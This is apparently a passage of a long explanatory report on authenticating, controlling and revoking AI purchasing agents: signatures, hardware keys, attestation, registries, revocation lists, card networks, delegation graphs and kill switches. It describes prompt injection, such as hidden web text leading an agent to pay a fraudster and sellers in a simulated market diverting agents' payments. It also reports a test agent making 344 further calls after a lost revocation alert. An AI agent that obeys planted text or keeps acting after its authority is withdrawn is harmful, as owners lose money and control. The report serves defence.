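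Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and Major works at Google. Their draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), became an IETF working-group document on 1 September, according to its version history, but it is not yet a standard.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can publish keys on a new website and sign every request correctly.

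The signature may also cover only the shop's domain name and a period of validity, which the draft recommends keeping to 24 hours or less. Until such a signature expires, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to the same shop, so a signature that the agent made to view a catalogue could accompany an order. The agent can avoid this by also signing the page address, the type of request and a hash of the contents. The draft leaves the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory hash would slow down large uploads. A purchasing agent should include it, since the quantity and delivery address are in the contents.

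Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature. Visa adds a registry of agents that it has approved, and merchants or the companies that deliver their websites check signatures against it, as VentureBeat reports. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant reconstructs the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol also has signatures for recognising the customer and for payment.

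Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives an example of an agent browsing a shop for a Visa cardholder. The agent's signature is valid for one hour and includes a one-time value that lets the shop detect a repeated request.

| What the signature covers | Key-bound OAuth token | Web Bot Auth, minimum | Cloudflare's browsing example for Visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
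| Page address | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Type of request | Yes | Optional | No |
| Contents of the request | No | Optional | No |
| Time | When the agent signed | Start and expiry | Start and expiry, one hour apart |
| One-time value | Required | Recommended | Required |

Visa examines each agent before approving it for its registry and can later remove it. Web Bot Auth alone provides neither safeguard. How well the registry protects merchants depends on how carefully Visa examines each agent.

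### Where the agent keeps its key

Proof of possession makes security depend on protecting the private key rather than the token. If the purchasing agent keeps its key in an ordinary file on the office computer, malicious software can copy the file, and an attacker can then sign orders from anywhere. Secure hardware prevents this by generating the key internally and never releasing it. The agent sends the hardware data to sign and receives the signature.

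Many phones and laptops contain a *secure chip* that does this, and the small firm could use one at no extra cost. Banks and certificate issuers use *hardware security modules*, larger devices that can sign thousands of messages a second and erase their keys if somebody opens the case. Cloud companies rent these out. A *protected enclave* is an area of a processor's memory that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, cannot read. It can hold a key and also run a whole program, so the firm could put the code that checks and signs mandates inside it.

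An issuer cannot tell from a public key whether the private key is stored in a chip or a text file. Some chips can therefore sign a statement that they generated the key and will not export it. The issuer checks this statement with the manufacturer's certificate before it issues the credential.

Secure hardware also limits copying of the agent. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent instance without binding it to hardware. If the owner copies the agent's files to a second computer, the copy cannot sign as the original because the key stays in the first computer's chip. However, two copies on the same computer can use the same chip, so the signature identifies the machine more reliably than the instance. The firm also cannot back up a key that cannot be copied, so it needs a new credential when the computer breaks.

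The main limit is that the hardware signs for any program with permission to use it. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who runs code inside the client software can obtain new signatures for as long as the software is online, even if the key can't leave the hardware. The attacker loses access when the owner removes the malicious code, whereas a copied key would keep working until the issuer revoked the credential. Access to a rented module may depend on a password or an API key, and the firm gains little if the agent keeps it in a settings file.

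### Proving which software is running

Someone with control of the office computer could replace the purchasing agent with a modified version and let it use the original's key. Attestation addresses this by making the credential depend on the software. It works roughly as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it.
2. The relying party sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
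3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. The relying party checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then looks for the hash on its list of approved programs.

A bank could run this check before it lets the agent start a payment. Or the hardware could release the agent's signing key only to a program with the approved hash, in which case shops would not need to change their systems.

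Someone has to update the approved list whenever the software changes. The relying party also has to trust the manufacturer and whoever judged the program safe. Even then, attestation identifies the program but does not guarantee how the agent will behave.

Many agents send their questions to a model on another company's computers. An attestation from the firm's own computer does not cover that model, so the model's developer would have to provide a second attestation. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, cannot replace that attestation because it does not prove that the described model is the one running.

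### Physical attacks on enclaves

Enclaves are also weaker than many buyers assumed. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which between them affected enclave technology from Intel and AMD. With access to the server and equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000, the researchers could read or alter data that the enclave should have protected. In the most serious cases, they extracted the keys that sign attestations, which let them forge attestations that passed as genuine.

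Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim that these products prevent attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. The products encrypt memory, but their designers gave up some protection against tampering to make them fast enough for large servers. Neither company offered a software update to prevent these attacks.

The risk of physical tampering depends on who might want to cheat and where the server is. If the small firm rents an enclave from a large cloud company, an attacker would have to get into a guarded building or bribe an employee. An operator that keeps the server in its own office already has the physical access it needs. Attestation from that server therefore gives a bank little protection against a dishonest operator, although it still helps against remote intruders. The bank could ask for evidence of where the machine is, or accept only small payments on the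 strength of attestation from an operator's own server.

### Binding Agent ID

Cryptography offers another way to prove which program ran, without trusting a processor manufacturer. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the agent's identifier combines a fingerprint of the program's code, a hash of the agent's settings, the user's identifier and a readable name. The user records the agent's identifier on a blockchain, where a shop can look it up.

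The agent runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes a program and produces a mathematical proof of the result. The proof shows that a program with the registered fingerprint produced the output, without revealing private data that the program used. A thief who had the agent's signing key but ran a different program could not produce a valid proof.

The prototype proves three things in sequence. It compares a picture of the operator's face with a stored template, checks the agent's settings against the blockchain, and then proves each turn of the agent's work. Each proof includes a check of the one before it, so nobody can skip or reorder steps, and the shop has to check only the last proof.

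Lin and colleagues measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory.

| Step | Running the program | Creating the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the operator's face | 9 ms | 15.0 s | 14 ms | 238 KB |
| Check the settings | 13 ms | 31.4 s | 28 ms | 488 KB |
| First turn of work | 17 ms | 40.1 s | 43 ms | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 19 ms | 37.7 s | 74 ms | 987 KB |
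| Third turn | 15 ms | 38.3 s | 93 ms | 1,236 KB |

The five steps took 73 milliseconds to run and about 162 seconds to prove. The shop would need less than a tenth of a second to check the result. The purchasing agent could wait nearly three minutes before reordering paper, but that delay would rule out most purchases that a customer is watching. The measured proofs also grew by about 250 KB at each step, although the paper's appendix gives a constant size of 150 to 250 KB. At that rate, a task of 20 turns would end with a proof of about 5.5 MB.

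In Binding Agent ID, the AI model runs outside the virtual machine, because proving the work of a large model would take far longer. The design instead proves that an answer came from a particular company's server, such as OpenAI's. The shop can't tell from this proof which model produced the answer or whether the answer was sensible.

The face check has a similar gap. It proves that two sets of measurements are alike, but the operator's own computer supplies both. Someone who controls that computer and has the stored template could submit the template as if it were a new picture. Requiring a face check before sensitive actions also doesn't suit an agent that must act when its owner is unavailable, such as one that reorders toner overnight.

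### A registry that cannot rewrite its past

Suppose a registry's operator changes an entry after a disputed payment, so that a firm appears to have authorised €5,000 instead of €500. A signature alone does not reveal the change, because the operator controls the registry's signing key and can sign the false entry. An append-only log makes such changes detectable by combining all its entries into a single hash.

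If the log has four entries, it hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Finally, it hashes those two results into one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. The shop hashes the third entry itself, combines the result with the hashes it received, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

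Each additional layer of hashing doubles the number of entries the log can hold, so the proofs stay small:

*2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, and 20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.*

A log with a billion entries would need about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The operator can also prove with a similarly short list that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. After the DigiNotar break-in, Google engineers developed such public logs for website certificates. A company can search them for certificates it never requested, and the small firm could use a log of agent credentials in the same way.

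A dishonest operator could show the shop one version of the log and the firm another. Each version would be consistent, so the shop and the firm would discover the fraud only by comparing roots. Independent organisations, often called witnesses, can prevent this by recording each root and signing only those that extend the previous one.

A proof that an entry exists also does not show that it is still in force. The registry could prove that the firm registered its agent in March and leave out the withdrawal in June. The shop therefore needs proof of the agent's current status, which requires a structure that stores the latest value for each agent. Ethereum, the blockchain Lin and colleagues used for their prototype, has such a structure, and a shop can obtain a proof of the value at a particular block. The shop must require a recent block, because a withdrawn agent could otherwise present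 a proof from before its withdrawal.

In the prototype, removing an agent marks it as deregistered but keeps its history for auditors. Each change to a registry on a public blockchain incurs a fee. Registering an agent took 507,763 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and updating one took 128,837. At an illustrative price of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit and €3,000 per ether, registration would cost about €15 and an update about €4. These fees are affordable for one purchasing agent but expensive for a firm that starts a thousand short-lived instances a day.

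A log cannot establish that an entry was true when somebody made it, so it preserves a stolen identity in the same way as a legitimate one.

### When a deceived agent signs

All four properties can hold while the agent does what an attacker wants. Suppose a web page about printers contains hidden text saying that the firm's usual toner supplier has moved to a new address, which belongs to a fraudster. The agent accepts this as true and orders €480 of toner. The mandate is unaltered, the key has never left its chip, the software is the approved version and the registry's history is complete. The chip signs the order because the request came from the firm's own agent.

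The attacker never needed the key, so protecting it better would not have helped. A secure chip often receives only a hash of the message it signs, so it can't tell an order for €84 from one for €840, let alone an honest supplier from a fraudulent one.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Microsoft Research, 2025) tested how easily purchasing agents can be misled in a simulated market, where AI agents bought goods and services for customers from other agents that represented businesses. Some sellers used manipulative tactics, ranging from invented awards to instructions planted in the text that buying agents read. Under the planted instructions, buying agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers. Those running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic. Newer models may do better or worse. The experiment did not involve credentials, but valid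 ones would not have protected the customers, because their own agents chose to pay.

A check outside the agent is harder to mislead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a test in which a strict policy check before each action cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, assuming that nobody had compromised the checker.

The firm could put such a check next to the key. The signing program would receive the whole order instead of a hash, compare the supplier, goods and amount with the mandate, and sign only if they matched. If the mandate listed approved suppliers by their verified identifiers, the program would refuse the order to the fraudster's address. It would still sign a bad order to an approved supplier, but the spending limit would cap the firm's loss.

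### Shops that do not check

These mechanisms work only if the shop checks them. According to Meunier and Major, websites today identify automated visitors largely by their network address and by a line of text in which the program names itself. An impostor can copy that name, but many agents still share API keys, so they could not offer a shop better evidence.

For its 2025 *Global Bot Security Report*, DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent test bots to almost 17,000 popular websites. Only 2.8% of the sites stopped all of them, down from 8.4% a year earlier. The company profits from alarming results, and its test measured whether sites could detect bots, not whether they verified an agent's signature. Still, a site that doesn't detect a bot is unlikely to check which agent it is.

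Web Bot Auth does not require shops to treat signed and unsigned requests differently. Most web requests, including almost all from people using ordinary browsers, are unsigned, so a shop that refused them would turn away nearly all its customers. If it treats both kinds alike, an impostor can leave out the signature. A shop could let anyone browse but require agents to sign when they pay. An impostor could still pose as a person at the checkout, so the shop would also need a way to recognise automated orders, or a payment method that works only for the agent whose credential is attached to it.

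## How does an order to deactivate an agent reach every place where it can pay?

Suppose the owner of a small firm notices that her purchasing agent is buying toner from a seller she doesn't know. The agent has a credential that suppliers check, a payment token from the card issuer, logins at several shops and a sub-agent that buys paper. No single order reaches all of them, so she has to decide what to stop first and whom to tell.

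### Four ways to stop the purchasing agent

To deactivate an agent is to end its ability to transact. The owner can attempt this in four ways, and each leaves something running.

| Step | Who carries it out | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | Issuer | Orders at shops that check its status | The agent pays at shops that don't check, or logs in with a stored password |
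| Suspend the payment token | Card issuer or network | New payments with that token | The agent orders on invoice, or pays with another card, a bank transfer or stablecoins |
| Freeze the account | Bank | New payments from that account | The agent orders on invoice or pays from another account |
| Stop the software | Whoever runs the computer | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Other copies, sub-agents and queued orders carry on |

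Suspending the token is usually the best first step. It takes effect in one place, the owner can reverse it, and her own card keeps working. Freezing the account stops more payments, but it also delays wages and rent. Stopping the software protects the money least reliably, because a thief who has copied the agent's key can keep ordering from another computer. Even after revocation, the agent may keep its registrations and trusted connections. South therefore distinguishes revocation from "de-provisioning", the permanent removal of an agent's identity from every system that holds it.

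Even combining the steps may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. Its controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the program exit, but a remote worker later reads the queue and completes the reservation. Similarly, if the purchasing agent had scheduled an order for six o'clock in a supplier's system and the owner stopped the agent at five, the order could still go through.

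Zhu and Wang propose ending the agent's authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and having every service that could complete an order install a barrier against requests that still rely on it. In their scripted tests, a scheduled action went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only ended the authority centrally, but the services rejected it when the barriers were in place. The controller must also account for messages in transit between services. If one service does not respond, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes it to success. The tests used no real outside providers, and a service that offers neither a barrier nor a way to query its pending work cannot take part.

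Suppliers also need to be told of a deactivation for a legal reason. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority at common law, but a principal who has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the change. A supplier that ships toner on Wednesday without knowing that the firm revoked the agent's authority on Tuesday may therefore still be able to bill the firm. The parties can agree by contract on who must notify whom. A supplier that had agreed to check a status list before each sale would find it harder to claim that it had no notice.

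### How a shop learns of a revocation

A shop can check the signature on a credential without contacting anyone, but the signature remains valid after the issuer withdraws the credential. The shop therefore needs a separate way to find out about the withdrawal.

*A revocation list* is a signed file of the serial numbers of withdrawn credentials that have not yet expired. A shop downloads it every few hours or days and can then check any number of agents offline. If the issuer revokes an agent's credential just after a download, the shop won't find out until the next one.

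*A live query* checks one credential at the moment of purchase. On the web, this usually means the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The shop sends a serial number, and the issuer's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra network step as an acceptable trade-off in most cases. The query also reveals to the issuer which agent is at which shop, and when, which is a more serious drawback. The agent can avoid this by fetching the signed answer itself and attaching it to the order (stapling). The shop must then refuse orders that lack an answer, and a revoked agent can reuse its last "good" answer until that answer expires.

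A *compact status list* holds one bit per credential, which is 0 while the credential is valid and 1 after revocation. Each credential contains its position in the list. A list for a million agents takes 125 kilobytes before compression, and much less afterwards if the issuer has revoked only a few. Some formats use two or more bits per credential so that they can also record a suspension. The shop downloads the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which agent the shop is checking. However, the position is a unique number, so shops can use it to recognise the agent. A shop that has seen it once can also keep checking the list and learn months later that the firm has withdrawn its agent.

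Credentials that expire within minutes need no status check, because the issuer deactivates an agent by refusing to renew its credential. If each credential lasts five minutes, one agent needs 288 a day, and 10,000 agents together need about 33 a second. The parties' clocks also have to agree. Sharif advises tolerating clock differences of up to five minutes, which could double the life of a five-minute credential.

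With *pushed alerts*, the issuer notifies the shop as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines signed messages for this, including one that ends a session. Receivers can accept messages as they arrive or collect them at intervals. The sender must either know which shops deal with which agents or send every revocation to every subscriber, including shops that have never dealt with the agent.

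| Method | Longest delay | Load | If the status server is down | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next download, often hours | One file per shop, longer with each revocation | The shop uses its last copy until that expires | Which shops download it |
| Live query | Seconds, or until a stored answer expires | One query per purchase | The shop must refuse the order or take the risk | Which agent is at which shop, and when |
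| Compact status list | Until the next download, often minutes | One small file per shop | The shop uses its last copy until that expires | Which shops download it |
| Short-lived credential | The rest of its lifetime | One renewal per agent every few minutes | Agents stop when their credentials expire | When each agent is active |
| Pushed alert | Seconds | One message per subscriber for each revocation | No alert arrives, and the shop goes on accepting | Which shops subscribe, and perhaps for which agents |

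When a payment system cannot check whether an agent has been revoked, it can either allow the payment (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). Failing open lets revoked agents pay, while failing closed blocks agents that are still authorized until the outage ends.

### What happened with web certificates

Web browsers have had to choose among these methods for more than two decades. In 2015 a team from Northeastern University and other institutions tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Desktop browsers often failed to check whether an issuer had revoked a website's certificate, and mobile browsers never checked. At the time, issuers had revoked about 8% of the certificates that websites were still presenting, many of them after the Heartbleed bug exposed private keys.

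Live queries slowed page loading, and browsers that used them generally failed open, meaning they accepted a certificate if the query got no answer. Failing closed would have made thousands of websites unreachable whenever one issuer's server broke down. But an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the status query too, so a browser that fails open will accept the attacker's revoked certificate. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. That year, Chrome replaced most live queries with a short list of important revocations that Google compiles and sends out.

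Issuers have since begun to drop live revocation queries too. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, shut down its OCSP service, which had been answering roughly 340 billion queries a month, in August 2025. It gave privacy as the main reason, because it could learn from each query which website somebody was visiting. It still publishes revocation lists, and it now offers certificates that last about six days. Under industry rules, the maximum lifetime of an ordinary web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in 2029. In 2025, Firefox began downloading a compressed record of all known revocations instead, at about 300 kilobytes a day.

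Sharif's draft certificate for agents, by contrast, recommends an OCSP query on every interaction and calls for issuers to update their answers within 60 seconds of a revocation. Such frequent checks are easier to justify for purchases than for page views. An agent buys far less often than a person clicks, and a half-second delay at checkout is tolerable. If a shop refuses a purchase because the check gets no answer, it loses one order, whereas a browser with the same rule could block the whole web. The privacy objection is stronger for purchases, though, because the issuer would receive a record of where the firm shops. A compact list that shops download every minute or so would protect privacy much better, though revocations would take slightly longer to reach them.

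Six-day certificates would do little to stop a faulty purchasing agent, which could spend its whole weekly limit before its certificate expired. Web certificates change slowly because a website keeps the same identity for years, but an agent that runs for less than an hour can have a credential that lasts no longer than its job.

### Alerts that arrive and have no effect

Pushed alerts look like the fastest remedy, but a sender can easily mistake delivery for success. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

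1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts an alert in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the alert.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway that could let the agent act starts to refuse it.
6. No further action by the agent takes effect.

The researchers tested the later stages on 16 rented servers. Eight gateways guarded a file store and a database, and two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the path between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored each alert, so the sender's records showed successful delivery, but the alerts never reached its four gateways, and 112 of the 225 attempted actions went through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when they repeated the test on a second set of servers. No action went through when the path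 was open.

The share of 112 in 225 follows from how the researchers divided the work between the two receivers, so it does not indicate how often such faults occur. Liu and colleagues also had a live AI agent do ten tasks twice each. When the gateways refused it after a revocation, it made 31 further attempts and gave up. When the alert stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed a file or a database.

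Regular polling does not automatically recover a lost alert, because the sender removes each alert from its queue once the receiver has acknowledged it. A second, independent way to fetch revocations helps more. In a simulation with 1,000 gateways where 20% of deliveries failed selectively, combining push alerts with this second method let through fewer than one outdated request per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways regularly checked a log. The combination needed more messages, and at a failure rate of 50% it exceeded the overhead limit the researchers had set in advance.

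The issuer of the purchasing agent's credential should ask each system that decides whether to refuse a payment to confirm that it has received the deactivation order, and resend the order until it does. The issuer could also attempt a test purchase with the revoked credential to see whether the shop declines it.

### What each second of delay costs

The money at risk depends on how fast the agent spends and how long it takes to stop. *VERA*, by Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), suggests budgeting for outdated authority by multiplying the rate of operations by the sum of the cache lifetime and the time that a revocation takes to spread. Someone must first notice the fault and decide to act, so a fuller estimate is:

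*loss per agent = the smaller of (a) the remaining limit and (b) spending rate × (detection + decision + spread)*

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the faulty agent spends €0.50 a second and has its full €500 left. Detection takes 60 seconds and the decision another 30. Shops store an agent's status for up to 300 seconds before they check again, so the agent can keep spending for up to 390 seconds and spend up to €195. An alert that takes effect within 5 seconds of the decision reduces those limits to 95 seconds and €47.50.

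| How the news spreads | Time until the agent stops | Loss per agent | Loss for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops check again after up to 300 seconds | 390 seconds | €195 | €1.95 million |
| Alert takes effect in 5 seconds | 95 seconds | €47.50 | €475,000 |

The first row shows the worst case. If the revocation comes at a random moment, shops will check again after 150 seconds on average. But a malicious agent could try one shop after another until it found one that still had outdated information, so the worst case is the safer basis for planning.

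Once alerts are fast, almost all of the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding to act. Cutting the alert's spread time from 5 seconds to zero would save €2.50 per agent, while cutting detection from 60 seconds to 10 would save €25. The assumed 60 seconds is optimistic for a small firm whose owner checks invoices once a week. At €0.50 a second, the agent spends its €500 in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. If nobody notices for 11 minutes and 10 seconds, the order reaches shops with a 300-second delay too late to save any of the money. With the fast alert, it is too late after 16 minutes and 5 seconds.

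Automatic detection can come close to the assumed figure in some cases. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers planted a false credential where attacking agents would find it and revoked any agent that used it. Three agents lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served them the credential. All 58 of their later requests failed, and the other agents kept working. The sample is very small, and a planted credential cannot expose an agent that merely orders too much toner. In another run, a legitimate agent that already held the right key used the planted one and lost its access too.

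Fast revocation helps less when an agent spends quickly. At €50 a second, the agent reaches its €500 limit in 10 seconds, long before anyone has detected the fault, so the full €500 is lost with either method. Only the limit caps the loss, provided that something outside the agent enforces it on total spending. South also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations. If it allows ten orders of at most €20 each, the agent cannot spend more than €200, however late the revocation arrives.

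### Following the order through a card network

Card payments are easier to stop than payments made with credentials that shops check themselves. The network sends each new card payment to the card issuer for approval, which already includes a live status check. Once the issuer or the network suspends the agent's token, the next payment fails without any shop having to be notified.

What the suspension can no longer affect depends on how far each purchase has got.

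| State of the purchase | Effect of suspending the token | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has filled a basket but not paid | The payment fails | Nobody needs to |
| The card issuer has approved the payment, and the goods are still in the warehouse | None | The shop, by cancelling the order |
| The shop has shipped the goods and submitted the payment | None | Nobody, though the firm may return the goods or dispute the charge |
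| A subscription charges the agent's token | The next charge fails | The shop, by ending the contract |
| A subscription charges the firm's ordinary card | None | The shop, or the card issuer if the firm asks it to block that payee |

When a card issuer approves a payment, it makes a commitment to the shop. If it approves €480 for toner at 10:00 and suspends the token at 10:05, the shop can still ship at 16:00 and collect the money. The owner therefore has to find the approved payments that shops have not yet submitted, which her bank normally shows as "pending", and contact those shops herself.

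*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) considers a purchase whose confirmation never arrives. Revoking the agent's authority prevents it from trying again, but does not show whether the first attempt succeeded. The paper recommends keeping a record of the attempt until the seller confirms the outcome. An owner who assumes that the order failed and buys the same item by hand may receive two deliveries.

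Cancelling an agent's card may not stop a subscription that the agent signed up for, such as a monthly plan for printer ink. A shop that stores card details starts each charge itself, without the agent. When a bank replaces a card, the card networks often send the new number to such shops automatically so that customers keep their subscriptions. In the EU, a customer can withdraw her consent to a series of payments, but she has to know that the series exists.

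A suspended agent may also still be able to pay when the card issuer's own system is offline. In stand-in processing, the network may approve or decline payments in the issuer's place, under rules the issuer set in advance. If the issuer has recorded the suspension only in its own system, the network has no record of it and may approve the agent's next order. The network also can't apply the weekly limit if only the issuer keeps the running total. Recording the suspension in the network's token system stops the agent's payments even when the issuer is offline, because the network has to look up the token before it can process a payment. The issuer can reduce spending over the weekly limit by setting a low stand-in limit for agents' tokens.

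### Instant transfers and stablecoins

A shop can cancel an order in the hours or days between a card payment's approval and its settlement. Instant bank transfers remove that interval. In the euro area, they reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, and banks have had to let customers send them since October 2025. The sender cannot revoke a completed transfer. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but this normally requires the recipient's agreement, which a fraudster will not give.

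The firm's bank controls every transfer from the account, so it can refuse the next one at once, but it has to act before the agent pays. EU rules entitle customers to set a maximum for instant transfers, per day or per payment, and a firm whose agent uses them has good reason to set one. The bank could also hold unusual payments for a few hours, but customers would lose the speed they wanted.

Stablecoins settle about as quickly, but the issuers of the two largest, Tether and Circle, have a control that bank transfers lack. They can block an address on the blockchain so that the coins there cannot move. This works even after the money has left the firm, if the fraudster has not yet passed the coins on or exchanged them for another currency. Returning the coins requires a further step by the company or a court order.

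The firm cannot use this control itself. It has to persuade the company to act, usually through the police or a court, and by then the coins may be gone. Holders can also see a freeze coming, because Tether's freezes need several approvals and the first is visible on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. The analytics company AMLBot estimated in 2025 that holders had moved about $78 million during such intervals. A freeze also covers a whole address, so if several agents share a wallet, it stops all payments from that wallet.

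The firm has more control over its own wallet. If a smart contract holds the coins, the firm can include a function that pauses payments or removes the agent's key, and the change takes effect when the blockchain processes it. The firm also has to deal with payments that the agent has signed but the seller has not yet submitted. With x402, the payment protocol for web requests, the seller can submit a signed payment until its time window closes. The firm can move the coins to another wallet before the seller submits it, and some stablecoins also let the payer cancel an unused payment.

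A compulsory delay can give a revocation time to take effect before a payment goes through. Suppose a €50,000 payment has to wait for 64 blocks on the blockchain and a revocation becomes final after 20. The owner then has 44 blocks to issue a revocation that will stop the payment. The same delay would be a nuisance when buying €84 of paper, so it makes sense only above a certain amount.

### Sub-agents and shared agents

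Stopping the purchasing agent should also stop the paper sub-agent it started. If sub-agents have their own credentials, those keep working after the parent's are revoked unless shops check the whole chain. South calls revocation along a chain "largely unsolved" when each agent can pass on authority without contacting the issuer, because the issuer may not know that the later agents exist. Short-lived credentials help, since a sub-agent can't renew its own after its parent loses authority. But according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens*, the delay in such a design depends on the depth of the chain.

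Revocation is harder when two agents share a sub-agent. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent and maintenance agent both send orders to the same delivery agent, which hires a courier's agent at another company. The owner then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the delivery agent. If the system revokes everything below that link, the maintenance agent loses its deliveries even though its own delegation is still valid. If there were no maintenance agent and the system revoked only agents inside the firm, the courier's agent would keep its authority after the delegation it came from had ended.

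VERA solves this by treating delegations as a graph, with agents as points and each delegation as an arrow. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as the firm. When somebody withdraws delegation *e* from graph *G*, the system revokes

*reach(G) − reach(G without e)*,

that is, the agents that a path could reach before the withdrawal and that none can reach afterwards. The delivery agent and the courier's agent stay active in the first case, because a path through the maintenance agent remains. Both lose their authority in the second.

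Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals of single delegations from workflows they had built with a common agent framework. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link was right in only 35.7% of cases. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49.0%, and missed agents in all 880 cases where authority had crossed into another organisation. VERA's rule was right every time because the researchers used it to define the right result. The comparison is more useful for showing how often the simpler rules go wrong, though the workflows were controlled examples, not a sample of real companies.

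If the owner withdraws both agents' delegations in the same minute, the system has to remove both arrows before it looks for remaining paths to the delivery agent. If it evaluates each withdrawal alone, it finds that the delivery agent still has the other delegation and revokes nothing. In random test graphs, evaluating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

VERA determines which agents to revoke, but other systems must deliver that decision. It also treats any one delegation as sufficient, so a payment that needs two approvals would require a different rule. The delivery agent may continue under the maintenance agent's authority, but it must stop spending the purchasing agent's €500. Zhu and Wang would require it to switch explicitly to the remaining authority before it does anything else. Otherwise, it could use that authority to complete an order it began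 under the withdrawn one.

### The kill-switch address in the draft certificate

Sharif's draft gives the owner a way to halt the software directly. One optional field of the certificate holds a web address, usually at the platform that manages the agent. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Somebody sends a signed request to the address, with the serial number of the agent's certificate.
2. The platform checks the request and must immediately halt everything the agent is doing.
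3. It marks the agent as revoked in its own records.
4. It should tell the issuer, which then updates the answers it gives to status queries.
5. It records who used the switch, when and why.

Nobody can restart the agent under the same certificate, so the firm needs a new certificate to resume work. For agents at level 4, which may take irreversible actions, the draft also allows a physical device that a person must operate.

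The fourth step is only a recommendation, yet shops depend on it. If the platform halts the agent without telling the issuer, the certificate still looks valid to every shop. That does no harm while the only copy of the key is on the halted platform, but a thief with another copy could keep buying until the issuer revoked the certificate. Sharif therefore describes the switch as adding to revocation, not replacing it.

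Each request names one certificate, and the draft provides no way to deactivate a group. Stopping a thousand instances with their own certificates would therefore take a thousand requests, unless the platform offers a way to stop them together. The draft also does not require the platform to halt sub-agents along with their parent. It advises shops to check that no certificate in the chain has been revoked, but this again works only if the issuer has been told about the deactivation. Every request must be signed, but the draft does not specify whose signature is sufficient.

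If the address is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. The address should therefore be on separate equipment from the agent, so that one fault does not disable both. The rule works only if the platform keeps testing the address, and an outage of the address alone would then stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

The draft defines no message to the card issuer. If the purchasing agent has signed up for monthly ink deliveries, the switch stops the agent, but the shop keeps charging the token until the owner has the token suspended too.

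## What can go wrong when agents can be switched off at once?

The kill switch in Sharif's draft handles only one certificate per request. That is too slow if 10,000 firms run the same purchasing agent and a faulty update makes every copy order too much. The agents' provider, the credential issuer or a card network would want a single command that deactivates the whole group. But the same command would stop 10,000 agents that were working properly if somebody sent it by mistake or stole the means to send it. There is little history of payments by agents, so most of the evidence on these dangers comes from web browsers, office computers and a stockbroker.

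### Honest agents stopped by mistake

To act within seconds, an issuer has to rely on software to flag agents that look harmful. When harmful agents are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest agents than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of a million agents are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 99 harmful agents and about 1,000 honest ones.

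| | Total | Stopped | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Honest agents | 999,900 | About 1,000 | About 998,900 |

Only 9% of the stopped agents are harmful. If the detector examined every agent each day and its errors were independent, a harmless agent would have about a 31% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once in a year.

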